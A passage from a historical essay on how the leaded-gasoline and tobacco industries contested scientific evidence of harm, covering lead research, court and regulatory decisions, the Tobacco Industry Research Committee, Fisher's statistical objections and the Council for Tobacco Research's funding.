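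This evidence did not prove that typical lead levels made anyone ill. Patterson wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", probably with adverse effects, but he had no study of Americans' health to support this. But if everyone has been absorbing a poison, the fact that most people seem well reveals little about its effects on them.

### Kehoe's letter and Senator Muskie's hearings

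The journal that published Patterson's 1965 paper had asked Kehoe to review it. Needleman quotes Kehoe's letter, in which he recommended publication so that Patterson might "speak in such a way as to display these faults". Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the subject, but also wrote that he had raised an issue nobody could ignore. Kehoe thought people's bodies had adapted to the lead, while Patterson thought a few thousand years of exposure was far too short for that.

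Another toxicologist called the conclusions "rabble rousing". He had just attended a World Health Organization conference where fifteen countries agreed that people's lead levels had not changed significantly in twenty years. Even if this was true, it did not answer Patterson, whose baseline was thousands of years earlier.

In 1992 Patterson wrote to Needleman that men from the Ethyl Corporation had visited him and tried to "buy me out" with research money that would produce results favourable to them. He told them that science would eventually shut down their operations. Afterwards, he said, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts, and some Caltech trustees asked his department chairman to fire him. Much of this rests on his memory nearly thirty years later, but his essay of about 1968 mentioned that the petroleum institute had cancelled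 its support, so that part is fairly secure. He went on working with money from the National Science Foundation and other public agencies.

In June 1966 both men testified before a Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution, chaired by Edmund Muskie of Maine. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, had already told the subcommittee that low levels of lead might cause subtle but serious harm, especially to children and pregnant women. Kehoe said that lead in gasoline was not a present hazard. Muskie asked whether medical opinion agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe said he doubted that many people would be as certain of this as he was. When Muskie asked if he was certain, Kehoe replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

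Kehoe also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war, despite growing traffic, because people were burning better coal. Needleman points out that a disproportionate share of the early samples came from industrial sites, which may explain the whole decline. Patterson told the senators that the National Air Sampling Network had found lead rising in the same city.

Patterson testified about a week after Kehoe. He argued that the body responds to a poison by degrees, with no sudden step between health and illness. When Muskie asked whether distinguishing natural from typical levels was a logical approach, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." Muskie said he didn't think the Public Health Service had that purpose. Patterson said this was why he couldn't understand the Service's recent report on lead in three cities. The Service had prepared it jointly with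 California's health department and the lead industry, and they had found no cause for concern.

California's health department later reexamined the same data, this time writing its conclusions without the industry, and reversed its position. In 1967, according to Patterson's essay, it acknowledged that leaded gasoline was the source of lead in city air and had raised lead levels in city residents' blood.

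### The National Academy of Sciences panel

In 1970 the federal government asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess lead in air for the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Academy staff chose the panel by asking people they knew and trusted for names. Needleman reports that no member had worked on airborne lead. The staff passed over Patterson and two other prominent scientists who thought the danger was serious, John Goldsmith of the California health department and Harry Schroeder of Dartmouth. A staff member told *Science* magazine that Goldsmith and Schroeder might have disrupted the committee. The panel's consultants included Kehoe and a colleague from the Kettering Laboratory, three DuPont scientists and one from Ethyl. Chow was also a consultant.

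Industry scientists drafted important parts of the report. Gordon Stopps of DuPont, who had argued in print for years that TEL was harmless, wrote on adult health and lead additives. Chow complained that companies' employees were writing about their own products. The academy answered that panellists served as individuals and did not represent their employers, but that does not seem to explain why it admitted Stopps and kept out Patterson.

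The report found no conclusive evidence that air containing less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre added to the lead in people's blood. The industry advertised it as a clean bill of health. Needleman, who became a party to the lead disputes, calls the report a failure. That failure may well have come from staff choosing agreeable colleagues rather than from any plan by the companies, but the effect was much the same. In 1978 the academy convened another lead panel, which included Patterson. The majority accepted that city air held 1,000 to 10,000 times the natural amount of lead, but Patterson thought their recommendations too weak and added a 78-page dissent.

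### Catalytic converters and the power to act before proof

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the government the power to restrict fuel additives, which the Surgeon General had lacked in 1925. The EPA could restrict an additive if exhaust from it would endanger public health or if the additive would damage pollution-control equipment.

The second ground mattered because of the catalytic converter. The act also required deep cuts in carbon monoxide and unburned fuel, which carmakers planned to achieve with converters. These pass exhaust over a thin layer of platinum and palladium, which speeds the reactions that turn the gases into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and stops it working, so a car with a converter needed unleaded gasoline whether or not lead harmed anyone. The EPA ordered large filling stations to offer unleaded from July 1974, in time for the 1975 models.

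General Motors had helped to found Ethyl but sold its share in 1962, and it no longer had much reason to defend TEL. In 1970 its president called for lead to be removed from gasoline, though the company was still reluctant to accept a deadline. *Clean Air Quotes*, a collection by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign group, quotes a company vice president telling Congress in 1972 that putting catalytic converters on every 1975 model might conceivably stop production altogether. General Motors fitted them to nearly all its 1975 American cars, and production continued.

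The converter rule alone would have ended leaded gasoline slowly, as drivers scrapped their old cars. In December 1973 the EPA also used its authority to protect public health, announcing that it would cut the lead in gasoline by 60 to 65 percent in stages. Ethyl and other manufacturers sued. They argued that the agency had not proved that lead from exhaust had harmed anyone, the same kind of proof Kehoe had demanded in 1925.

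A panel of three judges agreed with the companies. In March 1976 the full federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision by five votes to four, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. Judge J. Skelly Wright based his opinion on the meaning of the word "endanger". Wright reasoned that a person can be in danger without being hurt, so Congress must have meant the agency to act on a risk before any injury occurred. He thought the likelihood and severity of harm should be weighed together, so that a lower likelihood would justify action if the harm was more severe. Where a law was precautionary and the evidence lay at the frontier of science, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

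The agency still needed evidence, and it relied on estimates of how much lead people absorbed from air and dust, studies comparing lead in air with lead in blood, and medical evidence about the levels at which harm began. Each had gaps, but the majority held that the agency could judge them together, without one decisive study. The majority also held that the agency could count lead from exhaust as an addition to the lead people already got from food and paint.

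Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, thought that the best proof of future harm was past harm, and that after half a century of leaded gasoline the agency should have to show some. But hardly anyone had looked for subtle harm in people exposed to different amounts of lead, and without such studies past experience could not provide that proof.

### Lead in children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist then at Harvard, looked for this kind of harm. A blood test shows mainly recent exposure, and a child who swallowed lead at two may have fairly little in the blood by seven. Teeth store lead for years, so he collected baby teeth from first- and second-grade children in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns near Boston, and measured the lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel.

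*Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels*, which Needleman and his colleagues published in 1979, compared 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth and 100 with low levels. None had a diagnosis of lead poisoning, and the examiners did not know which group a child was in. The average IQ was 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group, and the high-lead group also did worse on tests of attention and language. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for five other factors, including the parents' IQ and the mother's education. Teachers, who also didn't know the lead levels, had rated 2,146 children. They more often described children as distractible, disorganised or unable to follow directions when the children had more lead in their teeth.

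A difference of 4.5 IQ points would be hard to notice in one child, but it matters across a population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of people score below 70. If everyone lost 4.5 points, that share would nearly double, to about 4.5 percent.

The study was nevertheless open to real objections. Children exposed to more lead were also more likely to be poor, and poverty lowers test scores for many other reasons, so the finding depended on the adjustments for confounders. With groups of this size and an ordinary spread of scores, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so leaving out or adding a modest number of children could have changed the result. The psychologist Claire Ernhart criticised Needleman's adjustments, his exclusion of many children, and the number of outcomes he had tested. She had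 reported harm from lead in her own 1974 study but found much weaker evidence when she followed the children up. In 1983 an EPA expert panel that included the psychologist Sandra Scarr concluded that Needleman's study neither supported nor refuted the claim that low levels of lead harm children, and it reached a similar conclusion about Ernhart's work.

Needleman answered the panel by reanalysing his data, this time also adjusting for the children's ages, and reported in *Science* in 1985 that the association remained. The EPA accepted the study as part of its evidence in 1986. The panel's objections were ordinary scientific criticism, and they improved the analysis.

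In 1990 Needleman was a government witness in a suit to make companies pay for cleaning up lead waste in Utah. Ernhart and Scarr were expert witnesses for the companies, and the lawsuit gave them access to his records. In 1991 they accused him, in a complaint to the federal office that handled scientific misconduct, of choosing his subjects and analyses to produce the result he wanted.

The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman then worked, first held an inquiry that found no fraud but could not rule out that he had misrepresented his methods. He demanded and got an open hearing, and in 1992 the hearing board cleared him of misconduct but criticised how he had described his selection of children. The federal Office of Research Integrity also found errors but no misconduct, and in 1994 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a correction.

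It was therefore fair to question who was in the study, and some of the criticisms were correct. A charge of dishonesty is different, because it threatens a scientist's career and can discredit his results even if nobody shows that the conclusions would change. Ernhart and Scarr made their charge twelve years after publication, when other researchers had found similar effects, and after working for companies that stood to gain. That is good reason to suspect their motives, but it doesn't prove bad faith. The reported efforts to get Patterson fired are a clearer case of harassment, because they were not based on any error in his work.

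Later studies settled the scientific question without relying on Needleman's 158 children. In *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled the records of 1,333 children whom seven research teams in several countries had followed from infancy or before. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and an increase from 10 to 20 with a further loss of 1.9. The effect per microgram was greatest at the lowest levels, where Kehoe had claimed there would be none.

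### Blood lead falls with gasoline lead

Between 1976 and 1980 the government ran a national health survey that included blood tests. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest and colleagues, 1983) analysed results from 9,933 people. Average blood lead fell 37 percent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while the lead used in gasoline fell by about half. Blood lead fell more than the EPA's models had predicted.

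Manufacturers objected that the parallel fall in gasoline lead and blood lead didn't prove that one caused the other. Canners were also using less lead solder, and the survey teams had visited different places in different years. The researchers checked for drift in the laboratory's measurements and found the decline in both sexes, in black and white people, and at every age and income level. The seasonal pattern was harder to explain by other causes. People drive more in summer, and blood lead rose and fell with gasoline lead from season to season. There was no obvious reason for exposure to lead from paint or solder to follow the same pattern.

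An experiment in northern Italy provided separate evidence that lead from gasoline entered people's blood. In the late 1970s, refiners supplied the region around Turin with gasoline containing lead from an Australian mine. This lead had an unusual mix of isotopes, which researchers then tracked in residents' blood. They estimated that gasoline supplied roughly a quarter of the lead in the blood of adults in Turin.

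The American survey appeared while the Reagan administration was considering whether to relax the lead limits to help small refiners. In 1982 the EPA tightened them instead. In 1985, after its economists calculated that the health benefits would be worth several times the extra refining costs, the agency cut the limit to 0.1 grams per gallon, less than a tenth of the previous level, effective January 1986. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

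Catalytic converters and health rules both contributed to the fall in lead, and it is difficult to separate their effects. New cars needed unleaded gasoline, so part of the fall would have happened even if Ethyl had won in 1976. But about a third of gasoline sales were still leaded in the mid-1980s, and the health evidence led to the removal of most of that lead. Needleman gives the average blood lead level of American children as 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 and 3.6 in the late 1990s. It has since fallen below 1.

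### The last sales and the harm done

Most rich countries stopped selling leaded gasoline by about 2000, while many poorer ones were still using it. In 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign to help the remaining countries change over. Innospec, the company that made TEL in Britain, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country still selling leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn it.

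The programme announced that the phase-out would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and save 2.4 trillion dollars. Those figures come from *Global Benefits from the Phaseout of Leaded Fuel* (Tsai and Hatfield, 2011), which extended estimates from countries with good data to the rest of the world. The paper gave a range of 1 to 6 trillion dollars for the savings, so the single figure is much less certain than it sounds.

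In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, about 5.9 points each. The researchers used national blood surveys for children born since the 1970s. For older people, who had not been tested as children, they estimated early blood lead from the amount of lead in gasoline at the time. They then applied the IQ losses that earlier studies had found at each blood lead level. The total therefore depends on estimated blood lead levels for the most heavily exposed generations, and it includes the effects of lead from paint, pipes and food as well as exhaust.

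Estimates of deaths vary even more. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global Health Burden and Cost of Lead Exposure in Children and Adults*, attributed 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019 to lead from all sources. The Global Burden of Disease project had earlier estimated about 900,000 for the same year. The estimates differ mainly because the earlier one counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while the later one also included its other effects on the heart and arteries. Neither estimate can separate out the deaths caused by leaded gasoline, because lead stays in bones for decades and in city soil for longer, and by the time it reaches someone's blood it has usually mixed with lead from other sources.

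## The tobacco companies' research committee, 1953–1964

The cigarette companies faced much stronger evidence in 1953 than the makers of leaded gasoline had in 1925, when nobody could name a member of the public whom it had poisoned. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported that recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales had risen from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis may have explained some of the increase, but recorded deaths rose as fast in country districts as in the cities best equipped to detect the disease. The two main suspected causes were smoking and air pollution, including exhaust fumes and dust from tarred roads.

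The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill ran a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Interviewers at twenty London hospitals questioned 709 patients with lung cancer and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and about the same age who had an illness other than cancer. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high in the cancer group (647/2 divided by 622/27), though a figure that depends on two non-smokers is very imprecise. Among the men who had smoked, 26 percent of those with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, about twice the share of those without it.

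The interviewers nearly always knew which patients were thought to have cancer, so they might have pressed them harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because 209 of the patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Biased interviewers would have exaggerated these patients' smoking too, but their smoking histories looked like those of the other patients without lung cancer.

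Ernst Wynder, an American medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar result a few months earlier. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3 percent were non-smokers and 51 percent smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Wynder and Graham estimated that among other hospital patients of the same ages, 14.6 percent were non-smokers and 19 percent smoked that heavily. The Harvard historian Allan Brandt, testifying as the government's expert witness in a suit against the cigarette companies, said that Graham was a heavy smoker who had doubted that cigarettes were to blame (*United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*).

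Wynder and Graham then tested tobacco tar on animals with their assistant Adele Croninger. A machine smoked the cigarettes and collected the tar, which the researchers mixed with acetone and painted on the backs of mice three times a week, as Becker Medical Library's *The Great American Smokeout* describes. Brandt testified that 58 percent of the mice developed cancerous tumours, while the Cancer Research Institute's *Smoke Screens* gives 44 percent. The lower figure is probably a share of all the painted mice, and the higher one a share of only those that lived long enough to develop a tumour.

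Until then, researchers had spoken only of a "correlation", because nobody had identified anything in tobacco smoke that caused cancer. Graham now told a reporter for TIME's *Medicine* that the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that cigarette smoke contained something that could produce cancer. This was a reasonable claim about tar on mouse skin. The experiments did not prove that smoke caused cancer in human lungs, but they made the hospital results more plausible.

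### The evidence after 1953

Patients in a case-control study may misremember or exaggerate how much they smoked. A cohort study avoids this problem because researchers record people's habits before they fall ill. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed about 200,000 men for nearly four years, during which some 12,000 died. They published their first results in 1954. Smokers died more often of lung cancer and heart disease, and Hammond and Horn estimated that smoking might account for up to 40 percent of smokers' deaths.

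Meanwhile, Doll and Hill followed about 40,000 British doctors. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers.

Joseph Berkson, who ran the statistics unit at the Mayo Clinic, argued that hospital patients and volunteers might not represent smokers and non-smokers in general. If sick smokers had been more willing than sick non-smokers to join Hammond and Horn's study, the smokers would have died at a higher rate in the first years even if smoking were harmless. But the difference should have shrunk as those sick men died. In a commentary on the dispute, Zwahlen, of the University of Bern, quotes the reply that the association with lung cancer was stronger later in the study.

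The pathologist Oscar Auerbach and his team looked for damage in the airway linings of dead men whose smoking histories they had confirmed. The examiners made about 30,000 microscopic examinations without knowing who had smoked. In 1957 Auerbach reported cell changes consistent with the theory that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. The industry continued to call the case against cigarettes purely statistical, which was misleading after these findings.

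Also in 1957, a study group organised by the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two federal institutes reviewed sixteen studies from five countries, all of which showed an association between smoking and lung cancer. The group concluded that smoking was a cause "beyond reasonable doubt" and that the government had enough evidence to start acting. It added that more research would be useful.

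### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

On 14 December 1953 the heads of the main cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, had called the meeting, and only Liggett & Myers declined. The group had not met since 1939, after a conviction for price fixing. Magazines had been publicising research linking smoking to cancer, and sales and share prices had fallen.

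The executives had in mind a public information committee. John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, doubted that this would work. He thought that if the companies simply declared the harm unproven, people would notice that they had an interest in saying so. He advised them to fund research and to put the word "research" in the committee's name. On 28 December the executives approved the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC).

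The tobacco companies announced the committee in January 1954 in a full-page advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which Hill and Knowlton's staff had written. It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the text and lists the signatories, which included associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners as well as the manufacturers.

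The companies began with the mouse experiments, which they called inconclusive while acknowledging that respectable doctors had done them. They wrote that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about which was responsible, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They mentioned the studies of human patients only as statistics that might apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. This poorly described the evidence of Doll and Hill, who had compared smokers with non-smokers among patients in the same hospitals.

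The companies also accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and pledged to help research "into all phases of tobacco use and health". They promised that a scientist of national repute would direct the work, advised by scientists with no interest in the cigarette industry. In March, George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, told tobacco distributors that if the industry had any thought that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow." Like Kehoe, who had made a similar offer on behalf of Ethyl in 1925, Weissman did not specify what evidence would be enough.

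Hill and Knowlton's early papers show what the firm thought its job was. Its staff wrote that the only problem was how to create public confidence "in a perhaps long interim when scientific doubts must remain". This might be an innocent forecast that the research would be slow, but a memo of 15 December by Timothy Hartnett, the Brown & Williamson president who became the TIRC's first chairman, is harder to explain that way. He wrote that cancer research could be only half an answer and that public relations was the other half. He expected one of the roughest hurdles to be "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop".

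### How the committee worked

Kehoe's laboratory had produced nearly all the data on lead in the general population, which let him decide what was known about it. The cigarette companies had no such monopoly, because cancer charities, universities and governments on both sides of the Atlantic were studying smoking. The companies could not stop this research, but they could influence whether the public regarded the question as settled.

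Paying for research suited this purpose better than denial. Each new study makes a company that denies the harm less believable, but a company that calls for more research can treat the study as one more contribution to an unfinished inquiry and point to its own spending as proof of good faith. The executives could have given the money to the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society, as many researchers urged at the time, but those bodies might have spent it on research into cigarettes. By setting up their own committee, the companies got credit for supporting science and kept some control over which questions were studied.

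The TIRC was in the Empire State Building, one floor below Hill and Knowlton. Its executive director, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training. A committee of company lawyers oversaw the work with possible lawsuits in mind, and the firm's staff attended the scientific advisers' meetings for ten years. In 1954 the TIRC hired Robert Hockett of the Sugar Research Foundation as associate scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

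The scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a biologist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had founded a well-known laboratory for mouse genetics. Little thought of cancer as a constitutional disease, one that depends mainly on a person's physical makeup. At his first press conference, he described himself as "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". He was a respected scientist and need not have been pretending. Hill and Knowlton executives and company scientists had picked him, and his existing views suited the companies well.

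In 1959 Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, with no mention of tobacco. This research was safe for the companies, since a biologist studying how a virus makes a cell divide out of control might learn something important about cancer but nothing that would implicate cigarettes. Every discovery would also show how much about cancer remained unknown, which Little could cite as a reason to wait. He argued that studies concentrating on cigarettes might "stifle or delay" the search for the basic origins of the disease.

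This position is weak because people can identify a cause long before they understand how it works. John Snow showed that contaminated water spread cholera in London when nobody knew which organism caused the disease. The most direct studies of cigarettes would have compared smokers with non-smokers or tested the substances in smoke, but the TIRC paid for very little of either kind. Covington & Burling, a law firm that advised the industry, wrote privately in 1963 that most of the committee's research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

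The committee's publicity was much more direct. Three times a year it sent doctors and dentists a free bulletin, *Tobacco and Health*, whose circulation eventually passed 500,000. Its editors dismissed the big studies as mere statistics, but reported one statistical study that seemed to link heavier-than-average smoking with better-than-average survival. In November 1959, Surgeon General Leroy Burney published a review naming smoking as the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. Hill and Knowlton had learned its contents in advance, and reporters received replies from Little and others in time to include them in their first stories. Readers therefore saw the government's conclusion alongside the industry's rejection of it, as if the argument were evenly balanced.

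The outside scientists who advised the TIRC had some independence. The companies set up the Tobacco Institute in 1958 partly because these advisers strongly opposed using the committee for a more aggressive campaign. One of the institute's lawyers explained that a separate body would keep Little "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower". The lawyers also hoped to call him as a witness, and he would be more useful if he had stayed out of public arguments.

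### What the companies' own scientists wrote

In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a research scientist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed other scientists' published research for the company. He concluded that the rise in lung cancer probably came from new or increased exposure to something that causes cancer, and that studies of patients "tend to confirm" a relationship with heavy, prolonged smoking. His review shows that a company scientist could find the evidence persuasive before the company's president signed the Frank Statement in January 1954, which said there was no proof. Teague's wording was cautious, and the review does not prove that every executive who signed the statement knew that cigarettes caused cancer.

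Alan Rodgman, a chemist at the same company, learned more about cigarettes than outsiders knew. Earlier chemists had reported signs in smoke of polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds that includes several known carcinogens (substances that cause cancer). Critics objected that these chemists had identified the compounds only by how they absorbed ultraviolet light, which is not conclusive. In 1956 Rodgman isolated several of the compounds from the smoke of ordinary Camels, including benzpyrene, a powerful carcinogen. He wrote that this answered the main criticism of the earlier work and that the company needed a way to remove the compounds almost completely.

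By 1959 he had identified about thirty of these hydrocarbons, eight of which caused cancer on mouse skin. He noted that outside researchers had published the first definite isolation of benzpyrene that April, with data similar to his. So R. J. Reynolds had held this evidence for about three years while scientists elsewhere were still trying to establish it. During that period, Little argued that tobacco tar contained no known carcinogens.

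An honest inquiry into "all phases of tobacco use and health" would have needed Rodgman's results, although the presence of a carcinogen in smoke does not by itself show that smokers inhale enough of it to get cancer. In 1962 he wrote that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He also asked his employers how, if they really believed that smoke was harmless, they could justify withholding data about its contents.

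Others shared his view. Three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories in 1958 and met company research directors, members of the TIRC's scientific board and outside experts. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer, in the sense that it was an indispensable part of the chain of events leading to the disease. They added that the TIRC had done little that was constructive and that its repeated claims of "not proven" had discredited it. Their report is good evidence of intent, because they had no reason to exaggerate the case against their own product.

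### Fisher's objection

The companies could still quote some distinguished doubters. The most formidable was Sir Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of modern statistics and the theory of how to design experiments. In his lecture *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) argued that if smoking and lung cancer go together, smoking may cause the cancer, the early stages of cancer may cause the smoking, or something else may cause both. He mentioned a British statistician's observation that divorces were common in years of large apple imports, though nobody thought the imports caused the divorces.

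An experimenter can rule out the last two explanations by randomising. If a researcher assigned a thousand teenagers by lot to smoke thirty cigarettes a day and another thousand never to smoke, the two groups would differ systematically only in their smoking. Nobody could run such an experiment, and Fisher did not blame Doll and Hill for that. He complained that people had mistaken repetition for proof. Nineteen investigations agreed, but all had observed people who had chosen to smoke, so they might all share the same flaw. He was right about that, because a confounder that distorts one study of this kind will distort the others in the same direction.

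Fisher's preferred explanation was an inherited disposition to both smoking and cancer. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they develop cancer, so genes affect the disease. People largely choose for themselves whether to smoke cigarettes, a pipe or nothing, and he thought genes probably influenced that choice. If the same genes influenced both, smokers would get cancer more often even if cigarettes were harmless, and quitting would not lower their risk.

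Fisher supported this with a puzzle from Doll and Hill's data. If smoke damages the lungs, smokers who inhale should be in greater danger. But only 61.6 percent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 percent of the smokers in the comparison group. Fisher pointed out that heavy smokers inhaled more often than light smokers and also got more cancer, so there should have been more inhalers among the cancer patients even if inhaling had no effect. He wanted someone to explain the discrepancy, and he was annoyed that Doll and Hill had not asked the 40,000 doctors about inhaling.

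This was a fair request, but the puzzle was weaker than he made it sound. When Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed, allowing for age and sex, the difference in inhaling could easily have been due to chance.

Fisher also noted that lung cancer was rising faster in men than in women, although smoking had increased more among women. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so most women who had recently started smoking would not yet have developed it. Women's lung cancer rates climbed steeply in later decades.

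The rise in lung cancer was a serious problem for Fisher's genetic theory. A population's genes barely change in 25 years, but recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose fifteenfold in that time. In 1952 Doll and Hill had answered an earlier version of the theory by pointing out that a new environmental factor would still be needed to explain the rise. Fisher attributed the increase to better diagnosis and the growth of towns. To explain why smokers who quit had a lower risk than those who continued, he would also have had to argue that the people able to quit had safer genes.

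### Cornfield's reply

Cornfield and five colleagues answered the critics at length in their 1959 review, which a journal later reprinted as Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009), *Smoking and lung cancer*. Two of the six, Hammond and Wynder, were defending their own studies. The review's most important argument was based on the size of the effect. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and Cornfield and colleagues asked what an inherited trait would have to be like to account for the whole difference.

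Cornfield's inequality implies that the trait would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Even if it were eighteen times as common, carried by 90 percent of smokers and 5 percent of non-smokers, it would still have to raise a carrier's risk about nineteenfold. The theory is harder to believe for heavy smokers, whose relative risk Zwahlen gives as about 60. Even if every heavy smoker carried the trait, fewer than one non-smoker in 60 could have it.

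Cornfield and colleagues had shown how strong such a trait would have to be, and they observed that nobody had found one or even suggested a candidate. They had not proved that it was impossible, and their argument also allows a weaker version of Fisher's idea, in which an inherited trait accounts for part of the difference. But if the trait doubled smokers' average risk relative to non-smokers', and smoking multiplied everyone's risk by the same amount, smoking would still have to multiply it by about four and a half to produce the ninefold difference. The companies needed the trait to explain the whole difference, because a cigarette that multiplied the risk of lung cancer by four and a half would still be very dangerous.

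Berkson also suspected that something was wrong with the studies' method because they linked smoking to so many diseases. The six researchers replied that the London fog of 1952 had also killed people in several ways, and nobody doubted that the fog was responsible. Tobacco smoke contains hundreds of substances, and it would be stranger if they all had the same effect.

Brandt testified that Fisher and Berkson eventually became paid consultants to the tobacco industry. The payments have no bearing on whether Fisher's argument was valid, and Cornfield and colleagues answered it with arithmetic that anyone can check. The payments matter more for the claims that Fisher's audience had to take on trust. He told them that leading American statisticians were "exceedingly skeptical", and that the evidence did not justify frightening perhaps a hundred million smokers. Anyone who knew that cigarette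 companies were paying him would have had good reason to rely less on his judgment.

Fisher may well have been sincere, as he already favoured genetic explanations of cancer and had spent much of his career arguing for randomised experiments. The companies supported scientists who, like him, already doubted the evidence. They invited some onto the TIRC's board and gave these scientists' opinions far more publicity than they would otherwise have had. Fisher had asked for two investigations, into inhaling and into genetic differences between smokers and non-smokers. The industry's publicists had little need for the results, because they usually repeated his doubts as reasons to withhold judgment.

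By 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians had also concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and Little dismissed its report as the opinions of a small group. U.S. Surgeon General Luther Terry tried to choose a committee that nobody could dismiss this way. He excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, and three of the ten members smoked cigarettes. The committee published its verdict against cigarettes in January 1964. That March the companies renamed the TIRC the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), which later also paid for "special projects" that their lawyers selected.

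## Lawyers and the Council for Tobacco Research, 1964–2006

The Surgeon General's committee published its report on a Saturday, 11 January 1964, when the stock market was closed. The cigarette companies now had to respond to a government finding that their product caused lung cancer in men. The previous July, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, had proposed in a private memo that the industry admit the hazards and pay for serious research into removing them. He did not think the TIRC could do that research, because it "was conceived as a public relations gesture" and had functioned as one. He also wrote that nicotine was addictive.

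The companies went on disputing causation instead. In a press release from the mid-1960s, they said they knew of "no valid scientific evidence" that tar or nicotine was responsible for any human illness. According to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, smokers had been suing cigarette makers for ten years by the time the report came out. A company that admitted cigarettes cause cancer would have conceded the plaintiffs' main point in every case. The companies' lawyers therefore had a strong interest in what industry-funded scientists studied and wrote.

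### Two ways to pay for research

CTR had no laboratory, so it paid scientists at universities, hospitals and research institutes, mainly through grants and special projects. Harmon McAllister, its last scientific director, explained both kinds of funding in his written testimony for the companies, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*

Scientists applied to CTR for grants. The Scientific Advisory Board, made up largely of outside doctors and researchers, rated each application, and the scientific director made the final decision, nearly always following the board's advice. The companies set the yearly budget and contributed according to their shares of the cigarette market.

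The board did not review special projects. In December 1965 the scientific director told its members that his staff would soon begin some at their own discretion, mainly pilot studies and short work that did not suit a grant. A handwritten procedure in CTR's files shows that lawyers had a much larger role than this suggested. Someone called only "X" brought a proposal to the scientific director. If he approved, the companies' general counsels, their chief lawyers, also had to agree. X then arranged for the scientist to apply for funding, so the companies had chosen the study before the scientist applied.

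| | Grants | Special projects |
|---|---|---|
| Years of funding | 1954–1999 | about 1966–1990 |
| Who approved them | Scientific director, advised by the board | Scientific director and company lawyers |
| Number | 1,335 | 120 |
| Total paid | over $300 million | about $18 million |
| Known publications | at least 6,400, including contract research | over 300 |

CTR also spent about $15 million on some 30 research contracts. One laboratory received $12 million of that, largely for experiments in which animals inhaled smoke. CTR's total spending, apart from special projects, was about $317 million. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, a page on a wiki about corporate influence, puts the special projects fund at $18.27 million, about 65 percent of it from R. J. Reynolds and Philip Morris.

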